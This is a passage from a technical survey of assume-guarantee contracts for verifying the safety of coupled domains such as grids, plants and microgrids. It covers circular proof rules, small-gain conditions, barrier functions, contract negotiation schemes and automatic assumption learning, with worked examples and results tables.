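Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, and both x and y start at zero. If y stays at zero, x′ is zero, so x stays at zero too. The same holds with x and y exchanged. Each component therefore meets the contract that it stays at zero if the other does. Yet x = y = t²/4 also solves the equations, because its rate of change is t/2 and the square root of t²/4 is also t/2. Another solution stays at zero for an hour and then grows.

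This solution has no first moment of violation, because both quantities are zero at time 0 and, for any later time t, were already above zero at t/2. Saoud and colleagues present the example with a single component whose output is fed back as its input.

The square root causes the problem because it magnifies small deviations by a factor that grows without limit as the deviations shrink. If y is one millionth, x grows at a rate of one thousandth, which is a thousand times as large.

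Saoud and colleagues rule out such cases by distinguishing two strengths of contract. A component satisfies its contract *weakly* if, whenever the assumption has held up to time t, the guarantee has held up to t. It satisfies the contract *strongly* if the guarantee also holds at the start and always lasts for some further time δ > 0. This δ replaces Abadi and Lamport's extra step, and it may differ from moment to moment. A network with loops is then safe under five conditions:

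1. Every component satisfies its contract at least weakly.
2. The guarantees of the components that feed into it imply its assumption about them.
3. A guarantee that has held at every moment before t also holds at t.
4. Every loop contains at least one component that satisfies its contract strongly.
5. If an assumption about the outside world holds for a history, it also holds for every initial part of that history.

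The proof shows that the safe period cannot end. If all guarantees hold at every moment before some time T, then by condition 3 they also hold at T. The strong components' guarantees then hold for a short time beyond T, and therefore so do those of the other components in each loop. The square-root pair fails condition 4 because both quantities can leave zero at the same moment.

Condition 3 depends on how owners write their limits. Saoud and colleagues take a component that copies its input instantly, connect its output back to its input, and require the value to stay strictly between −1 and 1. The connected system allows any continuous history that starts at zero, including one that rises steadily and reaches 1 after an hour. At every moment before the hour is up, the guarantee holds and will continue to hold for a little longer, but that extra time shrinks to zero as the hour runs out.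 Writing the limit as "at most 1" satisfies condition 3 but makes strong satisfaction fail, so the theorem correctly gives no assurance with either limit. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) keeps strict limits but requires one fixed δ for all times.

### Getting the extra time

Engineers can obtain strong satisfaction by delaying a component's output or by updating it only at fixed intervals. Saoud and colleagues show that either change removes the unwanted solutions from their square-root example, leaving only the one that stays at zero.

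Leaving a margin between one side's guarantee and the other side's assumption also works. In another of their examples, the state x follows x′ = √w − x, where w is the input. If w stays between 0 and 4, then x stays between 0 and 2, because at x = 2 the rate is at most √4 − 2 = 0. When x is fed back as the input, its guaranteed limit of 2 is below the assumed limit of 4. A continuous quantity needs time to cross that gap, and this time serves as δ. The pair can still leave zero, but it stays within its limits.

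The grid and the 90 MW plant have such margins, so the argument rules out 130 MW at 48 Hz if both start within their limits, each meets its contract up to every moment, and the frequency cannot jump. Two owners cannot use this argument to justify relying on each other if they negotiate contracts in which one guarantees exactly what the other assumes.

Two domains may also rely on each other if their equations are smooth enough. A rate is *Lipschitz* if a small change in the variables alters it by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root fails this condition at zero. For contracts that only require quantities to stay within set limits, Saoud and colleagues show that weak satisfaction is enough even in loops, provided that the equations are Lipschitz and meet some further technical conditions. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*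 (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) builds on this result. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), a Lipschitz system that stays robustly within limits, with the limit values themselves allowed, even satisfies its contract strongly.

Many domains are not this smooth. A circuit breaker opens suddenly, and a controller may switch abruptly between actions. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) extends weak and strong satisfaction to hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with jumps. The owners of two connected domains should at least record which interface variables can jump, because a margin gives no extra time when a variable jumps.

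### Safe pairs that a rule cannot prove safe

A proof rule is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true statement. Safety proofs require a sound rule, but if the rule is incomplete, owners may be unable to certify a safe pair of domains.

Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, found that several sound circular rules are incomplete. The properties these rules cannot prove are typically liveness properties, though some rules also fail to prove some safety properties. Namjoshi and Trefler took the simplicity of their counterexamples as a sign that the gaps would matter in practice. Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that no rule in a broad class of circular rules can be both sound and complete.

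The circular rule can fail to prove that a safe pair is safe. Suppose two plants each have an alarm level of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means failure. Every minute, each plant's level becomes 0 if the other's was 0 in the previous minute, and 2 otherwise. Both start at 0, so both stay at 0 and neither ever fails. But the contract "a plant never reaches 2 if the other never reaches 2" is false for each plant alone, because a neighbour at level 1 would make it fail. The circular rule requires both contracts to be true, so it cannot use them to prove the pair safe.

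The remedy is to add a statement that neither owner originally cared about, in this case that the level never reaches 1 either. Each plant stays at 0 if the other does, so the induction then works. Namjoshi and Trefler's new rule uses such auxiliary assertions and is both sound and complete. However, someone has to find the assertions, and they may involve quantities that a company would rather keep private, such as internal alarm levels. Completeness only means that a suitable proof exists when the domains are safe together, so a failed attempt to find one is no evidence that they are unsafe.

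Maier's dissertation instead uses rules that apply only under a side condition. The rules based on "non-blockingness" (roughly, that components cannot stop each other from continuing) are complete in various senses. It also proves the induction argument once in a general form, from which several known circular rules follow as special cases.

In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) also show that proofs using their circular rules can be converted efficiently into one-way proofs and back. A one-way proof treats the components as if they were connected in a pipeline, even when they exchange messages in both directions. To convert the proof for the gas network and the station, the network's owner first proves, with no assumptions about the station, that the pressure never fails before the power does. The station's owner then uses this to prove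 that neither the pressure nor the power ever fails. A regulator could therefore approve the two domains one after the other, although each depends on the other in operation.

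## How are the limits in a contract found when domains are physically coupled?

The grid and plant contracts contained numbers, such as 90 MW and 49.5 Hz, that the owners had already chosen. Such limits are harder to choose when two domains are physically coupled, because each owner's limit depends on the other's. A domain can stay near its normal state only if its neighbour doesn't disturb it much, and the size of that disturbance depends on how far the neighbour strays from its own normal state.

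### Two coupled domains

Let x₁ and x₂ measure how far two domains are from their normal operating points. Both change once a minute:

x₁ := 0.5·x₁ + c·x₂ + w₁

x₂ := 0.5·x₂ + c·x₁ + w₂

The symbol := means that the value on the right replaces the value on the left. Every minute, each domain's controls halve its deviation, and the coupling adds a fraction c of its neighbour's deviation. The disturbances w₁ and w₂ come from outside both domains and are at most 1 in size. Both deviations start at zero, and a deviation beyond 10 in either direction is unsafe.

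Without coupling (c = 0), each deviation stays within 2, because the worst value that can follow a 2 is 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. With coupling, the first owner has to assume a limit on x₂. If x₂ stays within A, then x₁ stays within any B that satisfies 0.5B + cA + 1 ≤ B, and the smallest such B is 2 + 2cA. The second owner does the same calculation with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

The two contracts fit together if each guarantee implies the other's assumption. Since the domains are identical, one number B can serve as both assumption and guarantee:

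B = 0.5B + cB + 1, so B = 1/(0.5 − c)

| Coupling c | Joint bound B | Within the safe limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0.3 | 5 | yes |
| 0.4 | 10 | yes, with no margin |
| 0.45 | 20 | no |
| 0.5 or more | none | no |

The contracts are circular, but each domain responds to its neighbour's value from the previous minute, so the induction over time makes them sound. They are also as tight as possible, because if both disturbances stay at +1, the two deviations rise together towards exactly the bound in the table. At c = 0.5, the same disturbances make the deviations rise by 1 every minute, so no bound exists.

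### The small-gain condition

The owners can see why the threshold is 0.5 by looking for the bound through repeated correction. At c = 0.3, both start with the bound for an isolated domain, which is 2. A neighbour at 2 raises each owner's bound to 2 + 0.6·2 = 3.2. A neighbour at 3.2 raises it to 3.92, and further corrections bring it to 4.35 and on towards 5. Each correction is 0.6 times the previous one. At c = 0.5 the corrections stay the same size, so the bounds go 2, 4, 6, 8 and keep rising, and above 0.5 the corrections grow.

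The factor 2c is called the *gain*. It is the amount by which one owner's bound must rise when the neighbour's bound rises by 1. It is 2c rather than c because a deviation lingers: half of it remains after one minute, a quarter after two, and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A correction that travels once around the loop comes back multiplied by both gains. The *small-gain condition* requires it to come back smaller:

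g₁ · g₂ < 1

Here that means (2c)² < 1, or c < 0.5. The condition applies to the whole loop, so the coupling can be strong in one direction if it is weak in the other. If x₂ affects x₁ with strength 0.6 and x₁ affects x₂ with strength 0.1, the gains are 1.2 and 0.2. Their product is 0.24, and the bounds are about 5.8 and 3.2. In a one-way chain, no correction returns to its source. Larger networks can have many overlapping loops, so engineers collect the gains in a matrix and require its spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) to be below 1. Corrections then shrink toward zero as they pass repeatedly through the network.

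The condition only ensures that finite bounds exist. It holds at c = 0.45, but the deviations can approach 20, twice the safe limit. So the owners still have to compute the bounds and compare them with the safe limit.

### When interval contracts are too cautious

Now reverse the sign of the second coupling and set c = 0.6:

x₁ := 0.5·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ + w₁

x₂ := 0.5·x₂ − 0.6·x₁ + w₂

An interval contract limits each deviation separately, so each owner must allow for the worst value in the neighbour's interval. The owners need B₁ ≥ 2 + 1.2·B₂ and B₂ ≥ 2 + 1.2·B₁. Substituting the second into the first gives B₁ ≥ 4.4 + 1.44·B₁, which no positive number satisfies. Centring the intervals away from zero doesn't help, because their half-widths must satisfy the same inequalities.

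Yet the joint system is safe. A high x₁ pushes x₂ down, and a low x₂ then pulls x₁ back down. Without disturbances, one step turns x₁² + x₂² into

(0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂)² + (0.5x₂ − 0.6x₁)² = 0.61·(x₁² + x₂²)

The distance of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin therefore shrinks by a factor of √0.61, about 0.78, every minute. The two disturbances together add at most √2, about 1.41. A distance R that satisfies 0.78R + 1.41 ≤ R can never be exceeded, and the smallest such R is about 6.5. Started at zero, both deviations stay within 6.5, well inside the safe limit. (The true worst case for either one is about 5.6.)

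The joint proof uses a disc, in which x₁ can be near 6.5 only while x₂ is near zero. A pair of intervals describes a rectangle, which also includes the corners where both deviations are large and have the most harmful combination of signs. The joint system never reaches those corners, but an owner who knows only the neighbour's interval cannot rule them out. Interval contracts also fail for the original pair at c = 0.6, which is unsafe, so their failure does not show whether a pair is safe.

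### Barrier functions

Few real domains have equations that an owner can solve by hand. A common tool for the others is a *barrier function*, a function h of the domain's state that marks out an invariant set. The set consists of the states where h is zero or positive. It must contain every starting state, lie inside the safe region, and have an edge that the state cannot cross. For a quantity that changes continuously, Tan and colleagues express the last requirement as

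h′ + a·h ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant. At the edge h is zero, so h′ cannot be negative and the state cannot leave. Deeper inside, h may fall, but ever more slowly as the edge approaches. In a contract, the inequality has to hold for every influence that the assumption allows the neighbours to have.

Tan and colleagues search for barrier functions only among polynomials. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is difficult in general, but easy if it is a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Software can search for such forms efficiently when there are few variables, but the search becomes intractable when there are many. This is the main reason for giving each component its own barrier function.

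Local functions can also combine into a joint proof that intervals would not provide. The disc above has the barrier function R² − x₁² − x₂², which is the sum of R²/2 − x₁² and R²/2 − x₂², one term for each domain. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses such sums. It builds a function and a matrix for each subsystem from data. It then proves that the functions add up to a barrier function for the whole network if the combined matrices satisfy a global condition, which has to be checked for all the subsystems together. The result covers monotone systems, in which raising one quantity never lowers another, so it would not apply to the opposite-sign pair.

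### Searching for limits that fit

*Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Chen, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for calculating contracts for systems with continuous states. Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier method that could generate valid ones automatically, and engineers had relied on intuition and trial and error. The method treats the neighbours' outputs as a bounded disturbance and calculates which guarantee each subsystem can give under each assumption. In the two-domain example, this is the relation B = 2 + 2cA. For harder subsystems, the method samples possible assumptions on a grid and records guarantees that the subsystem can certainly meet. A central optimiser then picks one assumption and guarantee for each subsystem so that all the pairs are compatible. Computation grows in proportion to the number of subsystems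 if each has few neighbours.

Once the owners have one valid set of contracts, they can tighten it by using each guarantee as the next assumption. At c = 0.3, each owner can begin by assuming that the neighbour stays within the safe limit of 10, which gives a guarantee of 2 + 0.6·10 = 8. Assuming 8 gives 6.8, assuming 6.8 gives 6.08, and the limits approach 5 from above. Every round yields a valid proof, so the owners can stop whenever the limits are tight enough. They can't stop the upward search that started at 2 early, because none of its intermediate pairs of contracts fits together.

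Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, and its subsystems stayed within the computed sets. The central optimiser needs a record of what each subsystem can guarantee under every sampled assumption, but it doesn't need the subsystems' equations.

### Negotiating contracts between neighbours

Tan and colleagues remove the central optimiser. Their other motive is that earlier methods checked a small-gain-like condition on local proofs without showing how to adapt the proofs if the condition failed. In their scheme, each subsystem has a fixed controller and a safe region, and exchanges limits only with its direct neighbours:

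1. Each subsystem keeps its safe region fixed and computes the largest neighbour influence for which it can still find a barrier function. This becomes its assumption.
2. With that assumption fixed, it computes the smallest region in which it can promise to stay. This becomes its guarantee.
3. Neighbours compare contracts. If every guarantee fits inside the assumptions that depend on it, the whole system is safe.
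4. If not, each subsystem shrinks its safe region to the part that all the subsystems it influences can tolerate, and the process repeats.

The same exchange can be applied to the two-domain example. At c = 0.4, a domain with a limit of 10 tolerates a neighbour deviation of (10 − 2)/0.8 = 10, so the contracts are compatible without any change. At c = 0.45, it tolerates only (10 − 2)/0.9, or about 8.9, but each owner can promise only to stay within 10. Both owners therefore reduce their limits to 8.9. With that limit, a domain tolerates only 7.7, and further rounds give 6.3, 4.8, 3.1 and 1.2. The search then fails, because outside disturbances alone can take a domain to 2. This result is correct, since the joint system can exceed 10.

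The guarantees that Tan and colleagues can prove for the search depend on how the subsystems are connected. If influence runs in only one direction, the scheme starts with the subsystems that influence no others and works upstream. It visits each subsystem once, so it always finishes. It finds suitable contracts if they exist in the form the method allows.

If all the subsystems and their safe regions are identical, they can share one contract. The search then either finds such a contract or shows that none exists in the allowed form, but this may take infinitely many rounds. In practice the user sets a stopping rule, and if the search ends because of that rule, it remains unknown whether such a contract exists.

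For a general network with loops and subsystems that differ from one another, Tan and colleagues prove that any contracts the scheme finds are correct, but not that it finishes or that it finds contracts whenever they exist. A grid and a plant that affect each other form such a network, as do most pairs of bounded domains.

The scheme requires polynomial equations and a local controller given in advance, and it can change each safe region or assumption only in size, not in shape. It also gives each controller access to its neighbours' current outputs. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, so Tan and colleagues advise merging some subsystems and running the scheme again. This would work for the opposite-sign pair, because the joint system has a barrier function.

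### Two tests of negotiation

The first test is a platoon of a leader and three followers in a single lane. Each follower must keep the gap in front of it between about 1.9 and 4.1, with a target of 3, and is affected by the speed of the vehicle ahead. Negotiation starts with the last vehicle, which tolerates speeds of the vehicle ahead up to 0.86 above or below the leader's. The safe region of the vehicle ahead would have allowed a difference of 1.56, so that region shrinks to meet the tighter limit. After two more steps, the first follower tolerates a difference of 0.14 between the speed of the vehicle ahead and the leader's. The vehicle ahead is the leader, so this difference is always zero and the platoon is safe.

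The tolerance falls quickly along the chain. With the same numbers, the scheme would fail with a fourth follower, because one vehicle would have to keep its speed within 0.14 of the leader's, although its permitted starting states already allow differences of up to 0.16. Long one-way chains can therefore use up the tolerance, even though the search always finishes.

The second test is a ring of identical heated rooms. Each room starts between 24 and 26 °C and must stay between 20 and 30 °C. In the first round, each room's contract assumes that neighbouring rooms stay between 22.9 and 27.1 °C but guarantees only that the room itself stays between 20 and 30 °C, so the contracts do not fit together. With the tighter region, each contract assumes 23.3 to 26.7 °C and guarantees 23.8 to 26.2 °C, so the contracts fit. Each calculation involves only three variables, however many rooms the ring has.

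However, the equations and constants printed in the paper do not support this result. When every room is at 25 °C, the control rule supplies no heat, while outside air at −1 °C cools all the rooms. Under these equations, they would eventually fall below 20 °C. The discrepancy may come from a misprint, but until someone resolves it, the test illustrates how negotiation works and is not evidence that such a building would be safe.

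### Measuring how much disturbance a domain can take

*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) uses each subsystem's *resilience*, the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement. For two subsystems, A and B, the method turns A's resilience into a limit on B's state and adds that limit to B's requirement. It then computes B's resilience, turns it into a limit on A, and continues until nothing changes.

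This resembles the negotiation of Tan and colleagues, but the requirements can be more varied. A subsystem may have to reach a target at an exact time or before a deadline, and its neighbour may have a different kind of requirement. In exchange, the guarantees cover only a fixed number of steps.

Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct if the procedure stops, but they don't prove that it always stops. With two subsystems, the assumptions are the largest possible among sets that limit every component of the disturbance to the same size. With three or more, each subsystem must divide its tolerance among its neighbours using weights that an engineer chooses. A poor division can assign tolerance to a neighbour that doesn't need it, so the assumptions may no longer be the largest possible.

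The linear examples have two or three subsystems and finished in three rounds. Their couplings are very weak. In the three-subsystem example, the coupling coefficients are at most 0.009, while the largest coefficient within a subsystem is 0.7. The small-gain condition would almost certainly hold in such a system.

The more realistic case is a direct-current microgrid with five units and a nominal voltage of 450 V. Two units supply up to 8 kW each, and three are loads drawing about 0.3 kW each. Every unit's voltage must be within 45 V of nominal at time step 15. Because the equations are nonlinear, the method uses an automatic solver to test larger and larger disturbances against each unit's requirement. It found that unit 5, a load with a single line to the rest of the network, tolerates a combined influence of ±24.73 from its neighbours. Unit 4, a load with three lines, tolerates ±75.66,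 and the other units' limits lie in between. In four simulations from random starting points, all the voltages were within the required band at step 15.

This shows that the method can handle a nonlinear network with loops. But the requirement applies only at step 15, so a voltage may leave the 45 V band before or after that step. The two sources can supply nearly eighteen times what the loads draw, so the test doesn't include a power shortage. Monir and colleagues give no computing times and leave controller design to future work.

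### Linear programs for very large networks

If every subsystem is linear, as in the two-domain example, the search can cover much larger networks. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) describes the limits with *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes, such as boxes and slanted boxes, formed by adding line segments together. The segments' directions are fixed in advance, and the search adjusts their lengths.

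The method measures the mismatch in a set of contracts. For each subsystem, it computes how far the region the subsystem needs extends beyond the region its contract promises, then adds up these distances. In the two-domain example at c = 0.3, suppose both owners promise to stay within 4. With a neighbour at 4, each needs 2 + 0.6·4 = 4.4, so each misses by 0.4 and the total mismatch is 0.8. If both promise 5, or both promise 6, the mismatch is zero and the contracts are valid. At c = 0.5, the total mismatch is at least 4 whatever the owners promise.

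Ghasemi and colleagues prove that this total is *convex* in the adjustable lengths, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. Each subsystem solves a small linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution also gives the direction to move each limit to reduce that subsystem's mismatch. The subsystems add up these directions, adjust all the limits and repeat. The search produces the controllers along with the contracts, and each controller needs to measure only its own subsystem's state. If the mismatch stays above zero, the user can allow more detailed shapes and try again.

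For a speed test, Ghasemi and colleagues placed random points in a square and coupled those that were close together. Each point is a subsystem with two state variables. They compared the method with two centralised ones:

| State variables | Coupling parameter | Central search, one joint controller | Central search, separate controllers | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.11 s | 0.87 s | 0.011 s |
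| 60 | 0.1 | 1,047 s | 192 s | 0.64 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | timed out | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timed out | timed out | 27 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timed out | timed out | 217 s |

The times for separate searches leave out the work of setting up the optimisation problems. More importantly, as the second column shows, Ghasemi and colleagues weakened the coupling as the network grew, because otherwise the problem might have had no solution. Some weakening per pair is reasonable, since each point has more neighbours in a larger network. But by a rough estimate, the total influence on a typical subsystem is still about fifty times weaker at 20,000 variables than at 100. The test therefore shows that the search is fast for thousands of weakly coupled domains, but gives no evidence that contracts exist when the coupling is strong.

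*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022) extends the method to limits that several subsystems share, such as a cap on their combined power use. The search can adjust the centres of the regions as well as their sizes, and the paper shows that splitting up the search produces contracts no more cautious than those a central search would find for the same kind of contract. In a power-network case study, the controllers recompute their plans during operation.

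### Choosing where to draw the boundaries

The methods above take the boundaries between subsystems as given, but Kanno and colleagues treat them as a design choice. Small groups of subsystems are quick to compute, but most of their neighbours' behaviour must be treated as unknown disturbance. Enlarging a group makes more of that behaviour known, because plans are shared within the group, but the computation takes longer. Kanno and colleagues looked for contracts that remain correct under any grouping, so that an engineer can change the boundaries without checking the logic again.

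Whether the contracts are correct depends on which assumptions a neighbour could break. Assuming that a pump stays below its physical maximum is harmless, because the pump cannot exceed it. For a given grouping, the contracts are correct exactly when every requirement implies the neighbours' assumptions about it and the breakable assumptions form no loop. The contracts are correct under every grouping if only one component makes breakable assumptions, or if all such assumptions concern a single component. In a one-way ring, this condition is also necessary.

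By this standard, the contracts for the two coupled domains are not acceptable, because each owner assumes something that the other domain could violate. They are valid only because of the one-minute delay in the equations. Kanno and colleagues do not use such delays, so their contracts place no extra demands on the controllers. A hard physical limiter on one of the interface variables would also remove the circular dependence, because it would make one assumption impossible to violate.

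The test system was a simulated ring of 12 units, each with a pump and two water tanks. Each pump also feeds the next unit in the ring, and its effect there is stronger than on its own tank. Every unit has to keep its water levels within limits for 300 seconds, and some units have stricter limits than others. In the results below, the margin is the worst-case distance from violating a requirement, so a negative value means the method could not guarantee success.

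| Grouping of the 12 units | Smallest margin | Longest computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | −2.18 | 0.34 s | at least eight units fail |
| Three groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 s | one group fails |
| Two groups of six | +1.24 | 27.28 s | all succeed |
| All 12 together | +2.83 | 161.89 s | succeeds |
| Groups of four, two, three and three | +0.82 | 5.44 s | all succeed |

The units that failed alone did so because each had to prepare for everything its neighbour's pump might do. They are not inherently unsafe, since the tanks and pumps are the same in every row and a joint plan meets all the units' requirements with margin.

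The last grouping takes about as long to compute as three equal groups of four, but it succeeds. Kanno and colleagues chose its boundaries so that only units with loose limits have neighbours outside their group. Tightening a single assumption can also make a guarantee possible. Pump 12 can run at up to 1.5 volts above or below its normal setting. Unit 1 could not guarantee its own limits when it had to allow for that whole range, but it could when it assumed a deviation of at most 1 volt, which unit 12's own requirement ensures.

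Grouping has a drawback when domains have different owners, because the members of a group must share their models, requirements, starting states and controller settings. A grid operator and a chemical company that cannot find separate contracts would therefore have to disclose these details to each other, weaken the physical coupling between them, or accept looser limits where safety allows.

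## Can software find the assumptions, and does proving parts separately save work?

The searches for limits in coupled domains adjust numbers in contracts whose form an engineer has already chosen. Programs and protocols often need assumptions about the order of events instead, such as "the warehouse never confirms an order before shipping it". These assumptions have no numbers to adjust, and for a long time people had to invent them. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solutions and that success depended critically on building suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified stand-ins for the neighbouring components.

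### The most permissive neighbour

The *weakest assumption* of a component is the most permissive condition on its environment under which the component still meets its requirement. In the two coupled domains from the last section, with c = 0.4 and a safe limit of 10, the first domain stays safe if its neighbour always stays within 10. It also stays safe if the neighbour stays at 0 except for a single minute at 15, because its own deviation then reaches at most 0.5·2 + 0.4·15 + 1 = 8. The weakest assumption allows both cases because it contains every neighbour history under which the first domain stays safe, whereas an interval contract with a limit of 10 excludes the second.

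An environment satisfies a component's weakest assumption exactly when the two, once connected, meet the requirement. A neighbour that violates this assumption can therefore cause a failure, whereas one that violates an ordinary assumption may be harmless.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, found a way to search for such assumptions automatically. Pacti can derive a missing condition once every component has a contract, but their method starts from the components themselves. It uses the one-way rule, in which a neighbour M₂ satisfies an assumption A unconditionally and a component M₁ meets its requirement P under A. Both components must have finitely many states, and P must be a safety property. The software repeats four steps:

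1. It proposes an assumption A.
2. It checks whether M₁ meets P whenever the neighbour behaves as A says. If not, A is too weak. The checker returns a counterexample, which is a history that A allows and that leads to a violation, and the software goes back to step 1 with a proposal that excludes it.
3. It checks whether M₂ satisfies A. If so, the proof is complete.
4. If M₂ can break A, the software replays the offending history on M₁. If M₁ then violates P, the system has a real fault. Otherwise A was too strong, and the next proposal allows that history.

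Their example is a small communication channel. A sender takes in an item, passes it to a receiver, and waits for an acknowledgement before taking in the next. The receiver delivers the item and then acknowledges it. Intakes and deliveries must alternate, starting with an intake. The software has to find what the sender must assume about the receiver.

The first proposal is that the receiver never delivers anything but is otherwise unrestricted. This is too weak, because the sender can take in an item, pass it on, receive an acknowledgement, and take in a second item even though the first was never delivered.

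The second proposed assumption is that the receiver delivers only after the sender has passed it an item, and acknowledges the item only after delivering it. The sender meets the requirement under this assumption, and the receiver satisfies the assumption, so the proof is complete.

If we replace the receiver with one that can accept several items before it delivers, the new receiver violates the second proposal, which happens to forbid a delivery after two passes in a row. The software therefore replays "pass, pass, deliver" on the sender. The sender never passes two items without an acknowledgement in between, so this history cannot occur and the assumption was too strong. After two more proposals, the software reaches the weakest assumption, and both checks succeed.

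The proposals come from L*, a general algorithm for learning a set of sequences through queries about it. L* checks whether particular histories are acceptable by simulating them on M₁, and records the results in a table. It treats two histories as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that is acceptable after one but not the other. In the channel example, L* at first treats the initial state and the state after one pass as the same. The first counterexample makes it try an acknowledgement in each. The acknowledgement is harmless in the initial state, because the sender is not waiting for one, but leads to a violation after a pass. L* therefore separates the two states, which gives the second proposal.

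Cobleigh and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with the right answer. If the weakest assumption needs n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The number of questions it asks about single histories grows in proportion to kn² + n log m, where k is the number of events in the interface and m is the length of the longest counterexample. If the computer runs out of memory first, an engineer can still learn roughly what the component needs from the latest proposal.

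The procedure could also suit two companies that keep their models confidential, although Cobleigh and colleagues did not design it for this. Only the third step needs the neighbour's model, and the neighbour could run that check privately. The companies would exchange proposed assumptions and counterexamples, which contain only interface events. Each counterexample would still reveal some of the neighbour's behaviour, so a long search might disclose a lot.

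### What separate checking costs

Cobleigh and colleagues tested the method on a model of the control software for NASA's experimental K9 Mars rover. Two of its components share a variable, and after the main component reads it, the other must not read it until the main component has cleared it. The method found a real violation of this rule with its fourth proposed assumption. Its largest single check visited 464 states, while a direct check of both components together visited 3,630. However, the learning procedure took 8.6 seconds and the direct check took 0.5. Cobleigh and colleagues considered the memory saving worth the extra time, but called the experiment preliminary.

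Whether separate checks save memory depends mainly on the size of the assumption. Suppose two components have a million states each. A joint check might have to visit up to 10¹² combinations, though it often visits far fewer because the components restrict each other's behaviour. If the assumption needs ten states, each separate check has at most 10⁷ combinations. If it needs a million, each separate check can be as large as the joint one, and learning requires many checks. The weakest assumption can need more states than the component itself, because it must allow for everything the component might have done that its neighbour cannot observe.

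Jamieson Cobleigh co-wrote two papers in 2008 that suggest different conclusions about automation. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) presents the result of five years' work on automating what used to be a difficult manual process. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) examined whether the automation saves work. For a set of systems and requirements, they tried every way of dividing each system's parts into two groups, which would mean 511 divisions for a system with ten parts. They used two verifiers, one of them the tool from the rover test, and gradually enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks.

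Separate checking could handle larger systems than a joint check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. According to the 2006 version of the study, this raises doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning. The 2008 version still calls the results discouraging but presents them as a guide to further research.

The study tried every two-way division, so a poor choice of boundary cannot explain the result. The owners of a grid and a plant cannot choose the boundary as freely as the researchers did, because ownership already fixes it. But the study compares separate checking with a joint check that someone can run, and no joint check is available where companies will not share their models. The study also measures how large a system each method can verify, which provides little evidence about the work saved when an owner replaces one component and the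 neighbours' proofs remain valid.

### Letting software choose the boundary

If only a few ways of dividing a system work well, software has to find them. In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur automated the choice of where to divide a system as well as the choice of assumption. Their method groups the system's variables so that as few as possible cross the boundary between groups.

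Zhu, He and colleagues (2009), in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, also tried to keep closely related variables together. For each variable, they listed the other variables that its next value depends on. They then used a data-mining technique to find groups of variables that often appear together, and gave each group a weight according to how strongly its members predict one another. A partitioning program looks for the division that cuts through the least total weight. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with Nam and Alur's and with checking the whole system, on eight public examples:

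| Example | Variables | Whole system | Nam and Alur's method | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1a | 23 | 15.77 s | 0.31 s | 0.32 s |
| s1b | 25 | 16.03 s | 0.60 s | 0.49 s |
| msi3 | 61 | 10.23 s | 3.53 s | 2.81 s |
| msi5 | 97 | 27.17 s | 8.81 s | 5.86 s |
| msi6 | 121 | 43.80 s | 12.11 s | 9.69 s |
| syncarb10 | 74 | over 1,200 s | 129.2 s | 76.13 s |
| peterson | 9 | 27.67 s | 113.8 s | 0.65 s |
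| guidance | 76 | 18.75 s | 4.11 s | 19.93 s |

Each method is faster than the whole-system check on seven of the eight examples. For "peterson", the smallest, one boundary makes checking four times slower than the whole-system check, and the other makes it more than forty times faster. For "guidance", the data-mining method gives the worse boundary. Zhu and colleagues suggest that most variables in that example interact with too few others to form useful patterns. The results probably make both methods look slightly better than they are, because Zhu and colleagues tried five settings for each example and kept a suitable one.

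These results look much better than those of Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, but the two studies are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measured time on examples of fixed size, while the earlier study measured how far a system could grow. If every added part multiplies the work by ten, a method that is fifty times faster can handle only one more part in the same time.

### Proofs that cover any number of parts

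More recent work on distributed protocols avoids going through states one by one. It uses an *inductive invariant*, a formula that describes an invariant set containing every starting state and no unsafe state, as "the level is at most 9.5 metres" did for the tank. For a large protocol the formula can be long and very hard to find. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, blame the condition that makes the set invariant:

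Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

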